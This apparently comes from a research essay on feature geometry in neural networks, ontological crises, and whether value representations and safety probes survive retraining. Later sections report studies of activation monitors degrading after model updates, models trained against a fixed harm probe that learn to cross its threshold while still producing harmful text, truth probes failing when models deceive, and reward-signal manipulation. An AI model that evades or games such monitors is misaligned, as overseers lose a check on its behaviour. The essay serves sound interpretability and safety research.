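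A feature can also have no natural division into latents. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle. Autoencoders with more latents divided the circle into shorter arcs, with one latent for each. In a simulation where the most common feature behaved like this, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to that feature. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the autoencoders stopped dividing the shape much sooner. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is typical of real networks. If autoencoders keep dividing real features as they did the circle, a count of latents that persist or disappear would mostly reflect how finely the autoencoder had divided a single feature.

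### Polytopes outside toy models

Researchers have found curves, clusters and cycles as well as single directions, but the opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons in the survey by Shi and colleagues all come from toy models. The circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found is an intermediate case, because they used real text but a toy network.

Even superposition has not been established in large language models, according to Barez and colleagues. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are often cited as evidence for it, but they can have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe how random starting weights can lead several features to share a neuron even in networks with room to give every feature its own dimension.

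Ge and colleagues ran the closest test of the toy model's geometry in a real language model by applying the formula for feature dimensionality to their crosscoders' latents. In Pythia-160M, the latents' dimensionalities added up to about 70% of the layer's 768 dimensions by the end of training. The total first fell and then rose around the time that most features formed, which suggests that the early features lost room to the new ones.

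A total of this kind can't reveal a pentagon, because it doesn't show how much of a dimension each feature gets. About 540 dimensions spread over 98,304 latents average 0.0055 each, far below the pentagon's 2/5. Even if nine-tenths of the latents were absent from that checkpoint and took up no room, the rest would average only 0.055. Splitting may have inflated the number of latents, so the network's own features may be less crowded. But the proof by Ivanov and colleagues that features divide into separate regular groups requires the total to equal the number of dimensions exactly, so it doesn't apply when the total is 70% of that number.

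None of these studies of language and vision models reports a pentagon, or a feature moving from its own dimension into a pentagon. This is weak evidence that pentagons are absent, because none of the teams was looking for them and an autoencoder could find a pentagon's plane but misplace its corners. To show that a language model contains a pentagon, researchers would need to find the same five directions with several different seeds, show that the five lie in one plane that contains no other features, and check that each direction affects the model's behavior separately.

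## What follows for something the system values?

A system can use a feature to choose actions as well as to recognize things. For example, a robot might track how warm a room is and pick the actions it predicts will keep the room warm. The feature and the reader that turns it into a score together form a value representation. If the feature moves to a new arrangement and its reader doesn't adapt, the robot could start pursuing something other than warmth, even though it still represents warmth accurately.

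### When the model of the world changes

Earlier work on whether goals survive a change of representation concerns a more drastic change. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is a utility function, a rule that gives a number to every state in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the function may not apply to them. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, so the agent can't work out how good a state is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things or properties the agent uses to model the world.

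One way to avoid the crisis is to give the agent goals about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because people who build agents usually care about the world outside the agent, and the agent might manipulate its reward signal instead of changing that world.

The alternative is to translate each new state into old ones. Let U be the utility function on the old states, and let φ be a map that gives, for each new state s, a probability for every old state t. The new utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

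U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t|s) U(t)

De Blanc's program searches for this map together with a second one from old states to new ones, and tries to make each model a good substitute for the other. If the agent translates its current state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

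In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map the program found matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second position to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third. The new utility function is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

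De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

The method always produces a utility function, but it may not be the one the agent should have. Suppose the agent valued the four old positions at 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that every step to the right was worth the same. De Blanc's map would value the five new positions at about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, which makes the first and last steps worth twice as much as the two in the middle. Equal steps of 0.75 seem more faithful to the old goal. To choose between the two functions, the agent would need further preferences about how to extend its values, such as a preference for smooth or simple functions.

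Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, objects to treating all such cases as one problem with one solution. Some changes alter how detailed a model is, as when physicists went from atoms to subatomic particles. Others change the context instead, as when an agent moves to a culture where pointing a finger is insulting. A goal may also turn out to concern something that doesn't exist, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. De Blanc's map cannot indicate that a goal no longer applies, because it translates every new state into a mixture of old ones.

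### When only the way of storing features changes

Unlike an ontological crisis, a reconfiguration leaves the network modeling the world in terms of the same features, so each state is still a list of values x_1 to x_n. De Blanc requires that φ match states one to one if two models have the same structure. Here φ can map each list to itself, so the utility function needs no translation. Mergers and losses are closer to ontological crises, because the network can no longer distinguish some of the states that it used to value differently.

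However, a network applies a reader to the hidden layer, not a utility function directly to the list of features, and the old reader may not work with the new arrangement. De Blanc did not discuss this case, but the same kind of translation could help. We could map each new hidden-layer state to the old state for the same input, then apply the old reader unchanged.

Unlike in an ontological crisis, we know the right answer here. If the system valued feature A before the change, a correct repair makes its score depend on x_A in the same way as before. But a perfect repair may not exist. When features are arranged in a pentagon, some different combinations of them have the same representation, so no map can recover every old state from the new ones.

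### A fixed reader in a pentagon

Suppose features A, B, C, D and E each have their own dimension and an arrow of length 1. A linear value reader points along A's arrow, so its score is exactly x_A. The network then moves the five features into the pentagon that Chen and colleagues analyzed, where each arrow has length 1.17. A's arrow still points in the same direction, and the reader doesn't change. If the features are in alphabetical order around the pentagon, the score becomes

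1.17x_A + 0.36(x_B + x_E) − 0.95(x_C + x_D)

A system that valued only A now also values B and E, and it treats C and D as bad.

Retraining the reader can't remove the effects of the other features, because they now share A's plane. If the features are independent and follow the same distribution, the linear reader that best predicts x_A gives scores of 0.40 for A, 0.12 for each neighbor and −0.32 for each non-neighbor, plus a constant. These scores are the old ones multiplied by 0.34, so the retrained reader ranks every pair of situations as the old one did. It explains 40% of the variance in x_A, which matches the feature's dimensionality of 2/5.

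A third option is to attach the value reader to the network's own output for A, after the bias and the ReLU have adapted to the pentagon. The table compares the three readers when the named features are at full strength and the rest are absent. It omits the retrained reader's constant, which is the same in every row.

| Features present | Score before the change | Fixed reader | Retrained linear reader | Reader after the ReLU |
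|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| C | 0 | −0.95 | −0.32 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0 |
| B and E | 0 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The reader after the ReLU does best when only one feature is present. But all three readers score B and E together, neither of which the system valued, higher than A and C together, which include the one feature it did value. The readers can also get single features wrong, since all three score A at a strength of 0.3 slightly lower than B at full strength.

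These errors matter more for a value than for a feature that the network only recognizes, because an agent that looks for the highest score will tend to find the situations where the reader is wrong. With the fixed reader, the best situation has A, B and E present and C and D absent, and scores 1.89. With the reader after the ReLU, the same situation scores 1.93, while A alone scores 1.09. An agent that once cared only about A would therefore try to add B and E. Such combinations may have been rare in training, but the agent's own choices would make them common. The effect resembles an adversarial attack in which the agent itself finds the inputs.

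### What each criterion implies for the value

The strict direction-based criterion gives the wrong answer here. It implies that the value is safe because A's arrow points the same way as before. It also wrongly implies that the value has been lost if all the arrows and the reader rotate together.

Comparing the angles between features corrects both mistakes but introduces another. Suppose features A and B have the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both rotate 90 degrees clockwise while the reader stays at (1, 0). The angle between A and B hasn't changed, but the reader now responds to B instead of A. A direction-based criterion for a value would therefore have to include the reader's angles to the features as well as the features' angles to one another.

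Under the functional criterion, the value is fairly safe on familiar inputs if only one feature is usually present, because the reader after the ReLU still gives A a high score and the other features low ones. Its safety is doubtful when valued things occur together in new ways. Suppose the system values both A and C, and adds up its outputs for the two. With dedicated dimensions, A and C together score 2, and either alone scores 1. In the pentagon, either alone scores 1.09 but the two together score 0, so the system would give up one to avoid having both.

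On the causal-role criterion, the value persists if the feature keeps its link to the system's choices. The fixed reader partly passes this test. Adding A at full strength raises the score by 1.17 whatever else is present, but the other four features now affect the score too. With the reader after the ReLU, C by itself no longer lowers the score, but adding A has no effect on the score when C is present.

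We could ignore the extra effects, as we did when we treated interference as a side effect rather than part of a concept's meaning, but that is harder to justify for a value. A concept of A can survive some false readings of B, but an agent that works to bring about B has in practice acquired a new goal. A sensible causal-role criterion for values would require that A still influence the system's choices and that no other feature gain comparable influence through the same reader.

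### Do probes for harm keep working?

No one seems to have tracked a value representation as its arrangement changed into a polytope. But researchers have tested whether probes and directions for harm, honesty or character traits still work after further training of a language model. A model may represent harm without valuing its avoidance. The experiments also test a fixed reader that researchers added, and further training may affect the model's own readers differently.

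*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports the most favorable results. Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe requests from safe ones in four base models, which are trained only to predict text. The safe requests also contained alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a Python process. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was a chat model, and the other was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning.

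The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by between 17 and 35 degrees. The probes' AUC (the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one) started at about 0.9 and changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the size of the change in AUC. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles alone would predict. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes don't use.

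Duan (2026) reports much larger losses in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The study used two chat models and four kinds of probe, which detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. It tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed. After fine-tuning, the probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and dropped below 0.70 in about 14%. Storing the weights at lower precision, which isn't meant to change what a model does, rarely had much effect.

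The information had usually survived. In the 42 cases Duan checked, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Readout misalignment, described in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, therefore explains these failures better than feature loss does.

Tsatsos and Duan both used a set of prompts called XSTest, and their results on it agree. Duan used it for the probe that detected requests a model should refuse. This was Duan's most stable probe, with large drops in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the probe that detected private information. How well a fixed probe keeps working seems to depend a great deal on what it detects, and success with one kind of harm may not carry over to others.

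AUC can also make a reader look safer than it is, because it depends only on how the reader ranks inputs. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but some harmless requests that used to fall below a fixed threshold may now cross it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes flagged 1% of harmless requests, then tested them on updated versions of the models. The share of harmless requests flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 cases and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

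A system that acts whenever a value passes a threshold could therefore change its behavior a lot even though its value reader still ranks situations in almost the same order. In the pentagon, if the system acted on any score above 0.3, the fixed reader would now make it act whenever B was present.

### Translating new states back into old ones

Some attempts to repair these probes closely resemble de Blanc's map. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new hidden-layer values to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. The study counted a probe as repaired if it recovered at least half its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70, and all 111 cases that needed repair met that standard.

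Shire and Kim found that maps of this kind preserved AUC but often failed to restore the false alarm rate. With one type of map, the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. Choosing a new threshold using stored harmless prompts worked better, and returned the average rate to its target in all nine cases from the first part of the study. So a map can preserve which situations a system prefers and still change what the system does about them.

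Another approach is to build a probe that depends less on absolute direction. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that score each input by its position relative to a set of reference examples, called anchors. In one case, training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests reduced the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points. For probes with a shared set of anchors, the average drop in that model was never more than 1.2 points. We would expect this if training mostly moves the hidden layer's responses together. Anchors would help less with a pentagon, because the relative positions change too.

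### Honesty, refusal and character traits

Directions that researchers use to change a model's behavior provide more direct evidence about causal roles. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a truthfulness direction by subtracting a model's average response to false statements from its average response to true ones. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with the chat version trained from it. On six sets of statements, the accuracy of a probe from the base model was within 4 percentage points of that of the chat model's own probe. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction in the chat model's hidden layer also changed which statements the chat model called true, and the effect was about as strong as with the chat model's own direction.

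Refusal gave the opposite result. When Du and colleagues erased the chat model's refusal direction, its rate of refusing harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%. Erasing the base model's refusal direction from the chat model left the rate at 95%. Adding the chat model's direction made the chat model refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%.

The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so most of the refusal behavior may not have existed before the later training. That training more plausibly built a new value representation than rearranged an old one, so the evidence doesn't show that a single value moved to a new direction.

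Once a model has learned to refuse, its refusal direction seems to transfer better. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, extracted safety directions from a chat model and used them to make small changes to the weights of eight related models, most of which other people had fine-tuned. On average, the eight had scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the chat model, and the changes raised their scores by about 8.5 points. In another family of models, safety gains tended to come with more refusals of harmless requests or a loss of general ability.

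Fine-tuning can also change which layer carries refusal. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes this in a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data. The original model's refusal direction still worked when researchers added it at the layer where refusal now appeared, reducing the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%.

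A model may also have several refusal directions. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers identified directions at different stages of their own safety training and tested them on three finished models. In each model, four to six of the directions, when added individually, made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. If several directions can produce the same behavior, the loss or rotation of one doesn't mean the model has lost the value.

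Character traits appear early in training and last a long time. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They prompted each checkpoint to write as an evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous character, and then as an opposite one. The difference between the model's average responses to the two prompts gave them a direction for each trait. Some usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of the model's initial training. Adding these early directions to the finished chat model made it express the traits more strongly.

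The earliest directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones, or an angle of about 73 degrees. By the strict direction-based criterion they represent different traits, but adding them still steers the finished model. Geometry may partly explain this, because adding a vector with a cosine of 0.3 also moves the hidden layer's activations along the final direction, by 0.3 times the vector's length. The result shows that the early direction contains something the finished model can use, but not that the model uses exactly the same direction throughout.

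It may also be unclear what a fixed honesty probe detected in the first place. If a model always gives true answers in the probe's training data, that data can't show whether the probe detects what is true or what the model is about to say. These differ only when the model starts to deceive, so the probe can fail then without any reconfiguration. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses truth probes that do worse than chance when a model deceives, with an AUC as low as 0.374 in one earlier report on deceptive prompts. A suitable linear probe can still recover the truth in such cases, so a low score doesn't mean the model has stopped representing it.

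### Why a value might keep up or fall behind

Ordinary training gives some reason to expect values to adapt along with representations. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* models features and their current reader as adapting to each other. A value's reader should therefore adjust to changes in the value's representation as long as the value influences choices that affect the loss. The model's own readers thus have an advantage over the probes that Duan and Tsatsos tested, because nothing corrected those probes.

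Training on other tasks gives no such correction. A model learning to write code, for example, may never have to refuse a harmful request during that training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifted during instruction fine-tuning in all three language models tested, with the largest shift early on.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on programming, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. After training on only these tasks, both models complied with more harmful requests than before.

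The team compared two ways to prevent this, both of which mixed the same safety examples into the training data. The first trained the model to give the refusals and helpful answers supplied with the examples. The Mistral model's rate of complying with harmful requests fell to 51 percentage points below its starting level, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 53 points. The second trained the model to match the original model's predictions on the examples, and both rates changed by only about 5 points. The first method rotated the refusal direction more than the second, even though it made the model comply with fewer harmful requests.

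Ruellan and Benavides-Prado conclude that keeping the original refusal direction is not a reliable sign of safe behavior. That is right, but a model can behave safely without keeping its original value. If it refuses many more harmless requests, for example, its standard for when to refuse has changed. On Mistral, the method that changed the direction less also changed the model's behavior less, so the direction was a reasonable guide to whether the model had kept its old policy. On the Llama model, this link is weak. After the first method, the model still refused most harmful requests when the team erased the refusal direction they had extracted, so its refusals must have also depended on something else.

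A probe can also become inaccurate because the model is trained against it. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* describes models that learned to satisfy a fixed harm probe by shifting their activations across its threshold, while still representing harm and producing harmful text. Updating the probe along with the model reduced harmful behavior much more.

Even if the feature and its reader still match, the system can come to value something more or less than before. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies models that pick up another model's preferences, such as a liking for owls, by training on its outputs. As a model acquires such a preference, its activity drifts along a direction that corresponds to the trait. In a Llama model, limiting this drift reduced the measured preference for owls from 17.8% to 0.6%. The model's concept of an owl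 could stay the same throughout such training, in which case a criterion for sameness of concept would not detect the change in how much the model favored owls.
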